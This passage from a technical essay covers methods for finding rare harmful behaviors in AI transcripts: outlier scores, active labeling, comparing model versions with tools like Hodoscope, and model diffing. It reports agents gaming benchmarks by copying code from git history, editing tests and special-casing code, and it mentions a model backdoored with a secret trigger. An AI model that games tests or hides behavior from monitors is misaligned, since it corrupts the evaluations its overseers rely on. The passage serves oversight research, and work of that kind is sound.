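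One way to get variety is to take examples from the edge of the cluster as well as its center. Suppose a model labels a cluster of 1,000 after reading the 25 summaries nearest the center and 25 drawn at random from the outermost 100. A harmful case in that outer group has a 25% chance of being read, compared with 5% if all 50 were drawn at random from the whole cluster. A case in neither group has no chance, so it is safer to include some examples from the whole cluster too. The method also works only if the summary mentions the advice, since otherwise the case will probably lie near the center.

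*Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) extracted key points from a set of news articles, used a mathematical method to choose a diverse selection, and had a model write a summary from those points. This covered more of the source articles than asking a model for a summary directly. Another approach has the model work out how common each opinion is before it summarizes. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), this approach can improve coverage of minority opinions in larger models but is less consistent in smaller ones, which may struggle to extract the frequencies.

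If the model must choose a name that fits most of the summaries, as in Clio, better examples won't stop the name from leaving out exceptions. A separate field could list the exceptions, with a link to each transcript where privacy rules allow, so that the name could describe the majority without hiding the rest.

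## Can outlier detection find the rare cases?

Clusters, labels and summaries all favor what many outputs have in common, while outlier detection looks for outputs that differ from the rest. A program gives every output an outlier score based on how far it lies from the others in embedding space, and a researcher reads the highest-scoring outputs first. An output can rank high without belonging to a cluster or a group of some minimum size. But the scores depend on the embeddings, so a behavior that barely changes an output's embedding will have little effect on its score.

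### Three outlier scores

The simplest outlier score is the distance to an output's *k*-th nearest neighbor, which is the same as HDBSCAN's core distance. Outputs with few others nearby get high scores.

A single scale of distance can mislead, because requests for poems may naturally lie farther apart than questions about tax forms. The local outlier factor (LOF) therefore compares an output's surroundings with those of its neighbors. It uses a one-sided version of HDBSCAN's mutual reachability distance, in which only the core distance of the neighbor *b* counts:

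reach(*a*, *b*) = max{core(*b*), *d*(*a*, *b*)}.

The density around *a* is 1 divided by the average reachability distance to its *k* neighbors. The LOF of *a* is the average density around those neighbors divided by the density around *a*. A score near 1 means the two densities are about equal, and a score of 2 means the area around its neighbors is, on average, twice as dense as the area around *a*.

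An isolation forest measures no distances. It draws a small random sample, commonly 256 outputs, picks one coordinate of the embedding at random and cuts the sample in two at a random value. It keeps cutting each part in the same way, usually up to eight times in a row, and repeats the procedure with many samples. An output in an empty region tends to end up alone after few cuts. If *h* is the average number of cuts needed to isolate it and *c* is the average for a sample of that size (about 10.2 for 256), the score is

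2^(−*h*/*c*).

A typical output scores about 0.5, and one that is alone after five cuts scores 0.71.

### How 20 similar cases hide one another

Suppose again that the 20 harmful transcripts lie within 0.05 of one another and 0.4 from their nearest ordinary neighbors, while an ordinary transcript is about 0.2 from its own neighbors. If *k* is 19 or less, the *k*-th nearest neighbor of a harmful transcript is another harmful transcript. Its distance score is then at most 0.05, compared with about 0.2 for an ordinary transcript, so it ranks as less of an outlier.

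| *k* | Distance score, harmful | Distance score, ordinary | LOF, harmful (ordinary is about 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | at most 0.05 | 0.2 | about 1 |
| 19 | at most 0.05 | 0.2 | about 1 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.81 |

The distance score changes abruptly at *k* = 20, but LOF changes slowly because at that *k* it still compares each harmful transcript mostly with 19 others in equally sparse surroundings. LOF can detect the group only when *k* is well above the group's size.

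HDBSCAN needs the opposite, a min_samples small enough for the 20 to count as a dense group. A researcher who doesn't know the group's size could compute the distance score for several values of *k*, such as 5, 50 and 500, and read the top of each list. Larger values also raise the scores of small harmless groups, so their lists will contain more crossword hints.

Isolation forests largely avoid this problem because they use small samples. Only 5% of samples of 256 transcripts contain any of the 20 harmful ones, so the harmful transcripts seldom make one another look normal. But the forests can miss a behavior that affects few of an embedding's coordinates. If it affects only 10 of 768, a series of eight random cuts has a 10% chance of using any of them.

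### What benchmarks count as an anomaly

Researchers usually test outlier scores on text by taking a collection that people have already sorted into categories and treating one category as anomalous. *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 methods this way on eight collections, after removing texts from the anomalous category until it made up 3% to 6% of each collection.

The table shows two measures for LUNAR, a neural network that builds on neighbor-based scores like LOF, applied to OpenAI embeddings. AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random ordinary text, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC is roughly the average precision as a reader works down the ranking. LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings had the highest AUROC on five of the eight collections.

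| Collection | Treated as anomalous | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News | entertainment stories | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| AG News | world news | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| N24News | food stories | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Emails | spam | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Text messages | spam | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Short texts sorted by emotion | fear | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Yelp reviews | negative reviews | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Film reviews | negative reviews | 0.65 | 0.22 |

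In the three news collections, an anomaly is a text on a different topic, and embeddings capture topic well. The reviews are closer to our problem because positive and negative reviews discuss the same things. Results on the reviews conflict, with an excellent score for Yelp reviews and a poor one for film reviews.

Film reviews were also difficult in a larger benchmark, *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025), which tested 12 methods on 12 data sets, using 33 kinds of embedding for most methods. When texts were scored by their distance to the third-nearest neighbor, the average AUROC across embeddings was between 0.84 and 0.95 for anomalies that were encyclopedia entries on another kind of subject, but only 0.57 for anomalies that were negative film reviews.

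With the best embedding for each data set, this simple distance score averaged 0.91, higher than any other method, including neural networks. But a researcher can't identify the best embedding without labeled anomalies, and the average over all the embeddings was 0.78.

Xiao and Fan also gave language models 100 ordinary texts and asked them to rate how abnormal other texts were. A 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral scored 0.73 on one set of film reviews and 0.82 on another, while the embedding methods scored no higher than 0.56 on either. Across all 12 data sets, however, Mistral averaged only 0.56, against 0.77 to 0.81 for the embedding methods. Having a model read the text seems to help when the texts differ in attitude. Both language models tested were small and are now old, so their averages are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

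None of these data sets contains language model transcripts, and their anomalies are far more common than the harmful advice in the running example. Even a prevalence of 3% is 150 times as high.

### Detectors that have already seen normal data

Both benchmarks also make the task easier by training their detectors only on ordinary texts. Each anomaly is then compared only with ordinary texts, so similar anomalies can't make one another look normal. A researcher with 100,000 unread transcripts has no set known to be ordinary to compare them with.

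Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) left the anomalies mixed into the data in *TAD-Bench*. They used the same 3,578 emails as Li and colleagues, including 146 spam emails, and one of the same embedding models. Li and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.93 with LOF, but Cao and colleagues got 0.50, no better than guessing, even after tuning the number of neighbors. They tried at most 40 neighbors, well below the number of spam emails, so LOF probably compared spam mostly with other spam.

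The distance score still reached 0.91 on the emails, but it failed on text messages, where its AUROC was below 0.5 with six of the eight embedding models and as low as 0.17. At 0.17, an ordinary message outscores a spam message 83% of the time. Cao and colleagues observe that spam forms compact clusters in both collections, but they don't connect this to the low scores. It would explain them if spam messages lie closer together than ordinary ones do. The good result on email suggests that the email spam was less tightly packed.

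Texts containing hate speech or offensive language were scattered among the ordinary ones, and AUROC rarely exceeded 0.6 with any combination of embedding and detector. Cao and colleagues attribute this to sarcasm, cultural references and missing context. Harmful advice inside competent meal plans would probably be scattered similarly.

### How many harmless transcripts would a reader see?

Suppose a researcher flags the 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts, and 10 of them are harmful. Recall is then 50% and precision is 1%. In general,

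precision = recall × prevalence / share flagged.

If a transcript takes three minutes to read, reading the flags takes 50 hours, or five hours per case found. Reading at random would take 250 hours per case. The ranking makes the search 50 times more efficient, although 99% of the flags are false alarms.

Benchmarks make precision look much better because their anomalies are common. The AG News test set included all the anomalies but only the 30% of ordinary stories left out of training, so anomalies made up about 12% of it. A detector that catches half the anomalies and flags 1% of ordinary texts would have a precision of 87% on that test set, but only 1% on our transcripts.

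AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, but it summarizes the whole ranking, while a researcher reads only the top. We can estimate recall in the top 1% by assuming that the scores of harmful and ordinary transcripts follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| AUROC | Recall in the top 1% | Expected cases among 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 13% | 2.6 |
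| 0.90 | 30% | 6 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 10 |

A detector therefore needs an AUROC of about 0.95 to catch half of the cases, and LUNAR reached that on only two of its eight collections, even with clean training data. For hate speech, Cao and colleagues usually saw about 0.6 at best. At that level, the researcher would read 1,000 transcripts and probably find none of the cases.

### Reading a sample of the outliers

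Few researchers can read 1,000 transcripts closely, and reading only the top of the ranking is risky because it may consist of hundreds of garbled texts or replies in an unusual language. With outlier-focused sampling, researchers avoid this by reading a random sample from a larger pool of high-scoring outputs.

Suppose the pool is the top 2,000 transcripts and contains 10 of the 20 cases. A researcher who reads 500 of them at random has a 75% chance of missing any given case, so the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. If the pool contains only one case, the chance of finding it is 25%. If it contains none, the researcher won't find any even by reading the whole pool. By comparison, reading 500 transcripts drawn at random from the whole collection gives a 10% chance of finding at least one case.

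Such a sample can't be used directly to estimate prevalence. On average, the 500 transcripts from the better pool contain 2.5 cases, or 0.5%, which is 25 times the true prevalence. The researcher can correct for this by weighting each case by the inverse of its probability of selection:

estimated prevalence = (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ/πᵢ

Here *N* is the size of the whole collection, πᵢ is the probability that transcript *i* entered the sample, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the transcript shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the transcripts read. If the researcher reads 400 transcripts from the pool of 2,000, π is 0.2, so each case found there counts as five. If they also read 100 of the remaining 98,000, each case found there counts as 980.

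The correction works only if every transcript could have been chosen. If all 500 come from the pool, π is zero for every transcript outside it, and weighting can't correct for their absence. The researcher would learn nothing about the meal plan that looked like every other meal plan. The researcher therefore has to draw some of the 500 uniformly at random from outside the pool.

A mixed sample gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate can be far off. With 400 transcripts from the pool and 100 from the rest, the researcher will usually find about two cases in the pool and none outside it, and estimate that the collection has about 10. About 1% of the time, they will find one outside the pool, which adds 980 to the estimate. The table compares ways of dividing 500 transcripts when the pool and the rest each hold 10 cases, for a true total of 20. The last column gives the standard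 deviation of the estimated total.

| From the pool | From the rest | Chance of at least one case | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 94% | no estimate for the rest |
| 400 | 100 | 89% | 99 |
| 250 | 250 | 74% | 63 |
| 62 | 438 | 30% | 50 |
| No pool: 500 from the whole collection | | 10% | 63 |

Reading mostly from the pool gives the best chance of finding a case, but the most precise estimate of prevalence comes from reading only 62 transcripts from it, because the many transcripts outside the pool contribute most of the uncertainty. An even split seems a good compromise here, since it estimates prevalence as precisely as simple random sampling and is over seven times as likely to find a case. However, none of the estimates is precise, because even the smallest standard deviation is more than twice the true number of cases.

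The uniform part also shows whether the outlier score is helping, because a behavior that is no more common in the pool than outside it isn't unusual in embedding space. It catches problems that are more common but don't look strange, too. If a behavior appears in 2% of transcripts outside the pool, 100 random transcripts have an 87% chance of containing at least one example.

### Letting a reader's labels guide the search

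With a fixed ranking, a researcher may have to read the same kind of harmless oddity hundreds of times. Rare-category detection uses the researcher's answers to decide what to show next. The approach goes back to *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (Pelleg and Moore, 2004), which gives the example of an astronomer with a huge set of sky images. Existing theories explain 99.9% of the objects, and 99% of the rest are uninteresting, such as satellite trails and optical artifacts. Only 0.001% of the collection is worth studying.

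Their method works in rounds. In each round, a program fits a statistical model to the data and selects a small batch of records, and an expert sorts the batch into categories. The program then refits the model using those labels. The expert can create, merge or redefine categories at any time. In our collection, a reader could label a few transcripts "crossword hints" and "garbled text", and the refitted model would include these as known categories.

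The difficult part is choosing the batch. Pelleg and Moore use a mixture model, in which the density at a point *x* is

*p*(*x*) = Σ *w*_c *p*_c(*x*),

where *p*_c is the distribution of component *c* and *w*_c is its share of the data. An obvious choice is to show the expert the records with the lowest density. In an illustration with 2,000 points in an X shape and a small circle of 100 points, this method picked the tips of the X and none of the circle. The expert would have to label nearly all the extreme points before reaching the small group.

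The weights *w*_c are part of the problem. Suppose a health component holds 20% of the transcripts, a crossword component holds 0.1%, and both are equally dense at their centers. A strange health transcript lies where its component is a fiftieth as dense as at the center. The component's weighted density there is 0.2 × 1/50 = 0.004, compared with 0.001 for the crossword component at a typical crossword transcript. The low-density method would therefore show the reader every crossword transcript before the strange health one.

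Pelleg and Moore's alternative, called interleaving, ignores the weights. It assigns each record to the component that fits it best, ranks the records within each component by how badly they fit, and takes the next record from each list in turn. They also add a background component for records that fit no other component, and take 20 records from it for every one from the others. In the X-and-circle illustration, the first batch included two points from the circle, and labeling those two was enough for the model to separate the groups perfectly.

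In a test on real data, a catalog of 1.4 million sky objects, an expert would have needed to label only about 250 before seeing a member of the smallest class, which had 24 records. Random selection would need around 41,000 labels for an even chance of finding one. On data from the space shuttle, interleaving found all seven classes in five rounds, while the low-density method took 11. But on a noisy data set about abalone, a shellfish, random selection worked best in the long run. Choosing the records whose classification by the model was least certain was often worse than choosing at random, because those records usually lay between known groups.

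The data sets had between 7 and 33 measurements per record, and in the sky catalog the classes reflected the shape and size of the objects. Text embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, most of which may be unrelated to the behavior. A class also counted as found once the expert had seen one member, so the experiments don't show how many of the 24 records an expert would eventually find.

A later paper, *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection* (He and Carbonell, 2007), uses the tightness of a small group to find it. The method looks for places where the local density changes sharply. It assumes that the density of the majority varies smoothly, so a sudden rise suggests a small group inside it. In our example, each harmful transcript has 19 neighbors within 0.05, while the ordinary transcripts around the group have none that close. The distance score with *k* =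 5 would rank the 20 harmful transcripts last, but a search for sharp changes in density would find them quickly. The paper reports that the method found each minority class with a fraction of the labels that random sampling or interleaving needed.

Harmless repetition, such as many users pasting the same prompt, can also cause a sudden rise in density, so the reader still has to pick out the useful groups. According to *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* (2026), a 2008 method by He and Carbonell assumes some knowledge of how common each class is. A researcher looking for an unknown behavior doesn't have that knowledge. If the 20 transcripts are scattered across 20 subjects, they don't produce a rise in density at all.

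## Does comparing two sets of outputs reveal them?

Comparing two sets of outputs can remove many of the harmless oddities from a list of outliers. If users asked for crossword hints as often before a model update as after it, the hints cancel out, but a behavior that came with the update doesn't. The comparison can also expose a behavior that is rare overall if it is concentrated in one model, one set of tasks or one stage of training.

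Suppose half of our 100,000 transcripts come from an old version of the assistant and half from a new one, and the new version produced all 20 harmful ones. Someone who could count the harmful transcripts would have strong evidence that the versions differ, because all 20 would come from the same version by chance only about twice in a million. But the researcher hasn't found them yet and can only compare how many transcripts each version has in each region of embedding space. The table assumes that all 20 lie in one region, along with ordinary transcripts that come equally from both versions. The last column gives the standard deviation of the gap between the two versions' counts if the versions behaved identically.

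| Ordinary transcripts in the region | From the new version | From the old version | Gap | Standard deviation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 510 | 490 | 20 | 32 |
| 100 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 11 |
| 10 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 5.5 |

The gap is clear only in the last row. Comparing the two sets removes harmless groups that both versions share, but it can't reveal a behavior whose embeddings are scattered among ordinary transcripts.

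### How Hodoscope compares groups

Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope around such differences. A researcher gives it at least two groups of agent runs, such as runs from different models on the same tasks, or from one model on two versions of the tasks. Hodoscope splits the runs into single actions, and a language model summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The model is prompted to leave out file and library names, so a search for a function gets nearly the same summary in any software project. Without this instruction, the embeddings might group actions by project.

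An embedding model converts each summary into 3,072 numbers, and t-SNE reduces these to a point on a plane. Hodoscope then estimates how densely each group fills each part of the plane. It places a small bell-shaped hill on every action and averages the hills within a group, which makes groups of different sizes comparable. If there are *K* groups, the density difference for group *g* at a point *x* is

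Δ_g(*x*) = *f*_g(*x*) − (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ *f*_h(*x*).

Here *f*_g is the density of group *g*, and the sum runs over all the other groups *h*. Hodoscope colors the plot red where the difference is positive, and a reviewer can click on any point to read the action it represents.

The width of the hills limits how small a group can be and still be visible. That width shrinks only with the fifth root of the number of actions. By Zhong and colleagues' formula, it is about 27% of the actions' spread on the plot for 940 actions and still about 14% for 26,000. A group of 20 actions that are close together can therefore blend into the actions around it.

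Hodoscope can also produce a reading list. It starts with the action that has the highest density difference, then repeatedly adds the action with the highest score:

score(*i*) = *w*(Δ_g(*x*ᵢ)) · min ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖

The minimum is the distance to the nearest action *j* already on the list. This distance keeps the list from filling up with near-copies of its first entry. The weight *w* runs from 0.1 to 1 where the group is overrepresented and from 0 to 0.1 where it is underrepresented. An action with a weight of 1 and a distance of 0.2 scores 0.2, so it ranks ahead of one with a weight of 0.1 and a distance of 1.5, which scores 0.15.

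### The shortcut in Commit0

Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on three collections totaling over 63,000 actions and found a previously unknown flaw in one of them. The benchmark Commit0 removes most of the code from a real software project and asks an agent to rewrite it. But the setup left the project's change history in git, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it. When Zhong and colleagues compared MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 other models, a cluster of git commands stood out among MiniMax's actions.

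OpenHands, which had run the benchmark, then removed the history and retested five models. Neubig (2026) reports the scores and running times in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
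| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

MiniMax-M2.5 lost most of its score and took nearly four times as long, as we would expect if it had been copying. The evidence that the other models copied is weaker. All the scores are multiples of 6.25 points, which suggests there were only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to three, and each of the other models solved two fewer, which could be chance for any one of them. Neubig takes the drops as a sign that these models also used the history to some degree. However, DeepSeek's model got faster after the repair, which we wouldn't expect if it had lost a shortcut.

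*Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, the tool's release post, mentions that Claude Opus, like MiniMax, had copied code from the history. A difference in how often models do something can therefore be enough to expose it.

In the other two collections, Zhong and colleagues recovered known problems. ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating. GPT-5's actions on these tasks formed separate clusters for editing the tests, adding special cases to the code and keeping hidden variables to satisfy the tests. None of these stood out on the original, solvable tasks. In the third collection, the researchers compared iQuest-Coder-V1 with four other models on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. An outdated setup had let iQuest find future fixes in the git history. Each discovery took the researchers under ten minutes and at most 12 actions,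 but they were using a tool they had designed.

### How soon does a reviewer reach a case?

Zhong and colleagues also measured how many of the target group's actions a reviewer would read, in the order each method suggests, before reaching a confirmed case. The table gives averages over ten runs, each on a random half of the actions. The percentages are the share of the target group's actions that show the behavior.

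| Method | Commit0 (17.3%) | ImpossibleBench (1.1%) | SWE-bench (3.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Distance only | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Cheaper models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope found a case of the behavior 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading. But comparing groups contributed little to this speedup on two of the three collections. Reading from the densest parts of the target group, without comparing groups, worked just as well on Commit0 and almost as well on SWE-bench. The evidence for comparison comes mainly from ImpossibleBench, where the behavior was rarest, and results there without comparison varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 72).

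Choosing the list's entries by distance alone spreads them across the plot and ignores density. Zhong and colleagues write that this did worse than random reading on two collections, but in their table its average is worse on all three. Each gap is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so the safest conclusion is that spreading the sample out doesn't help by itself.

Removing the summaries worsened results most on SWE-bench, where the first case dropped from third place to 31st. Replacing the models that write and embed the summaries with cheaper ones from 2024 made little difference. The default models cost about $35 for the 11,855 actions in that collection.

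To test HDBSCAN, Zhong and colleagues clustered the other groups' actions and ranked the target group's actions by how weakly they belonged to those clusters. They used the true labels to pick the best minimum cluster size for each collection (128, 256 and 2), which a researcher looking for unknown behaviors couldn't do. Even so, HDBSCAN was slower than Hodoscope on all three collections and slower than random reading on SWE-bench. It can identify actions that are unusual for the other groups, but it can't distinguish a one-off action from a pattern the target group repeats. The test used the flattened plot, so it doesn't show how outlier scores from the full embeddings would perform.

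A reviewer who finds one case early also may not find many more. On SWE-bench, the first 20 actions on Hodoscope's list contained 1.3 cases on average, compared with 0.7 in random order. On ImpossibleBench, they contained 1.2, compared with 0.2. Zhong and colleagues point out that the list is designed to move on to other patterns after the first few actions, so it is better suited to discovering a behavior than to counting how often it occurs.

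These behaviors were also far more common than the one in our running example. The git log command alone, the most visible part of the SWE-bench problem, made up 2.0% of iQuest's actions. In our example, someone reading transcripts in random order would need to read about 4,760 on average to reach the first of the 20 cases. A 23-fold saving would reduce that to about 210, but the tests give no evidence that the saving would hold for a behavior more than 50 times rarer than the rarest one tested.

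### Choosing what to compare

Hodoscope needs a comparison set, and the choice of set determines which behaviors it can find. If the old and new versions of our assistant gave the bad advice equally often, perhaps because they learned it from the same training data, comparing them would not reveal it, though comparing either one with another company's model might. Any such comparison may miss a misbehavior that occurs in only one run.

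The two sets should also contain the same tasks where possible. *Taxi* (2026) measured the similarity of agents' runs investigating possible security flaws in software, based on how often each kind of behavior appeared in each run. Runs by two different models on the same flaw had a similarity of 0.58, while runs by one model on two different flaws had a similarity of 0.29, barely above the 0.23 for unrelated runs. If the new version of our assistant got more questions about travel, travel could dominate the differences and hide a change in medical advice.

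Similar actions can also lead to different conclusions. In *Taxi*, pairs of models that disagreed about whether a flaw was real had behaved almost as similarly as pairs that agreed, with a difference of only 0.022. In one case, two models read the same three files in the same order, but only one concluded there was a vulnerability. Comparing only their actions would have missed the disagreement, so a researcher who cares about what agents conclude has to compare their conclusions too.

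### Having a model describe the differences

A language model can also read two sets of outputs and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that this worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. The language model's descriptions were typically more abstract.

These descriptions need checking. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods in which language models look for patterns in another model's behavior. The false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that are false, was often between 40% and 95%.

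*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that compares a model before and after a change and tests the differences it finds. The pipeline sorts prompts into contexts, such as questions on one theme, and gives the same prompts to both models. GPT-5 reads 20 pairs of responses from each context and writes one hypothesis about how the models differ. A judge model then reads the hypothesis and new responses from the same context, one at a time and without being told which model wrote them. It rates how well each response matches the original model on a scale from 0 to 100. A hypothesis passes if the ratings separate the two models better than chance, after a correction that keeps the false discovery rate at 5%.

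As a first test, Pope and colleagues instructed a copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a Buddhist or a narcissist. In every run, at least one hypothesis described the persona correctly, and on average 65% of the contexts did too. This shows that the pipeline can find a change that affects a large share of responses.

They then examined three changes that other researchers might make to a model. The table shows the average number of hypotheses that passed, with the average AUROC in brackets. Persona contains statements about values and personality, BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

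| Change to the model | Persona (135 hypotheses) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 (0.74) | 25 (0.70) | 13 (0.71) |
| Editing ten facts | 41 (0.63) | 37 (0.71) | 13 (0.71) |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

Some side effects were surprising. After the ten facts were edited, the model often started writing about politics in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, probably because one edit involved Tirana, the Albanian capital. It also became more willing to justify harm or deception, although a standard test that measured only whether it answered yes or no had shown almost no change. The model made to forget Harry Potter wrote vaguer and less accurate completions about unrelated people and things.

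### Does validation keep rare differences?

The comparison can miss a rare difference before validation. If the changed model gives the bad advice in 1 in 5,000 responses, the 20 responses for one context have a 0.4% chance of including an example. Across all 200 contexts in the table, GPT-5 would read 4,000 of the changed model's responses, with a 55% chance of seeing at least one example. If it saw one, it would still have to pick that response over everything else that separates the two models when writing a hypothesis of at most 100 words.

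Validation is harder still. Suppose that a share *p* of the changed model's responses show the behavior, that the original model never shows it, and that the judge recognizes every case but otherwise can't tell the models apart. The judge ranks a pair of responses correctly whenever the behavior is present and half the time when it is absent, so

AUROC = *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = 0.5 + *p*/2.

Pope and colleagues calculate the smallest AUROC that would be significant under a strict correction for 135 hypotheses. The last column shows that AUROC converted into a prevalence with this formula.

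| Responses judged per hypothesis | Smallest significant AUROC | Prevalence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.719 | 44% |
| 120 | 0.679 | 36% |
| 200 | 0.638 | 28% |
| 400 | 0.598 | 20% |

The correction they actually use is more lenient once several hypotheses have passed. The weakest hypotheses to pass had an AUROC of about 0.57, which corresponds to a prevalence of 14%. The figures also hold only if the judge's ratings rarely tie. If the judge gave every ordinary response the same rating, 12 cases (6%) among the changed model's 200 responses would be enough. At our prevalence, those 200 responses would contain 0.04 cases on average.

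The validation step therefore drops low-frequency differences, even when the hypothesis describes them perfectly. A hypothesis that fails may be false, or it may describe a real difference too rare to measure with a few hundred responses. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline evaluates typical responses and may miss rare failures.

Comparing outputs is much more likely to reveal a behavior that is rare overall but common in one context. If the changed model gave the bad advice in 30% of its responses in one of 200 equally large contexts, and never in the others, the overall prevalence would be only 0.15%. But within that context the AUROC could reach 0.65, enough to pass with 200 or 400 judgments. Narrow contexts therefore help, but only if the researcher's prompts include the one where the behavior occurs.

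Any statistical check will miss some real findings. When Madras and colleagues added one to existing methods, the false discovery rate fell to around their 10% target, but true discoveries fell by an average of 36% for the same number of queries. They don't report whether the lost discoveries were the rarer ones. A researcher worried about a few serious cases could list the rejected hypotheses separately and test the most alarming ones with more responses.

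### Producing more of the difference

A fixed set of prompts may never trigger a rare behavior. The agent in Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* writes its own prompts, compares two models' answers and uses them to decide what to ask next. When the difference between the models was subtle, such as different indentation in code, it almost always did better than a similar agent with access to only one model. It was better at identifying what had changed than at identifying when the changed behavior occurred.

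Larger differences can also hide the one that matters. Google DeepMind tried the agent on a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was female. The agent reported several differences from the original model, such as shorter answers and less formatting, and those the team checked seemed true. But it never reported the assumption about gender. The team attributes this to the test model, whose training had also changed much else, but ordinary training can have many side effects too.

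A developer with access to a model's internal calculations can exaggerate what training changed. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score called a logit. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) compares the logits before and after training and samples from

logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before),

where a larger α exaggerates the change more. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies a token's new probability by (new/old)^α and then rescales. If training raised a token's probability from 0.1% to 1%, setting α to 1 raises it further, to about 9%.

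Goodfire fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, 5% of it bad, then asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. Amplification raised the rate of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. Another model was trained to repeat a hostile phrase in response to a secret trigger. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 outputs normally and 1 in 50 with amplification. In a sample of 500 outputs, that would raise the expected number of cases from 0.1 to 10.

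Amplification requires the logits from both stages of training, and Goodfire tested it only on small models. It also generates new outputs, so it can't find the 20 harmful transcripts in an existing collection, although it might reveal that the assistant tends to give such advice. Because amplification makes rare behaviors more common, its outputs overstate their prevalence. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri address that problem with a related method, which mixes the logits of a model with those of a less safe variant. It estimates how often the original model misbehaves, using a thirtieth of the outputs ordinary sampling would need.

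## When does searching for a named behavior work?

A researcher who suspects a particular behavior can search for it. They write a description, such as "the assistant tells a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine", check every output against it and read the hits. This can find a case even if it is the only one in the collection, because the hits don't have to form a cluster or look unusual. How well the search works depends on the description and on the matching method, which can be a list of keywords, an embedding model or a judge model.

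### Three ways to apply a description

A keyword search, which looks for fixed words or patterns, works well when the behavior leaves a standard trace, such as the error message "command not found". But it misses any wording the researcher didn't list. In the SWE-bench collection that Zhong and colleagues studied, 132 of iQuest's actions looked through the git history with git log or git show. Only 79 involved git log, so a search for that command alone would have found about 60% of them.

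Ordinary language varies much more than commands do. A search for "stop taking" would miss the meal plan in which the assistant wrote that the tablet was no longer necessary. It would also match messages from users asking whether they could stop taking something, unless the researcher searched only the assistant's messages.

An embedding search converts the description into an embedding and ranks the outputs by how close they are to it. It can find outputs that are worded differently from the description, and it takes very little computation once the collection has embeddings. But the ranking depends heavily on subject matter, because the embeddings do. In the earlier simple model, a change of subject moved an embedding by 1 and the harmful advice moved it by 0.2. Suppose the description has the same embedding as a harmful transcript about medicines. A harmless transcript about medicines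 is then 0.2 away and the harmful meal plan is 1 away, so all the ordinary conversations about medicines would rank above the meal plan.

A judge model classifies each transcript by whether it fits the description. It can distinguish advice the assistant gave from advice the user only mentioned. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges show promise at detecting explicit signs of reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored), but that their effectiveness varies and subtler signs are harder to detect.

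| Method | Cost for 100,000 transcripts | Typical misses | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | almost nothing | wordings nobody listed | harmless uses of the same words |
| Embedding similarity | one embedding per transcript, reusable for any description | short remarks in transcripts on other subjects | ordinary transcripts on the same subject |
| Judge model | one model call per transcript for each description | behavior the judge considers normal | borderline cases |

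Combining search methods doesn't guarantee that the remaining outputs are free of misbehavior. For its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of agent runs, METR found natural misbehavior through unusual scores, keyword searches and manual review. People reviewed 2,690 runs. METR thought the other 8,229 were benign but estimated that 6% of them, about 490 runs, were mislabeled.

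### A cheap filter, then a stronger judge

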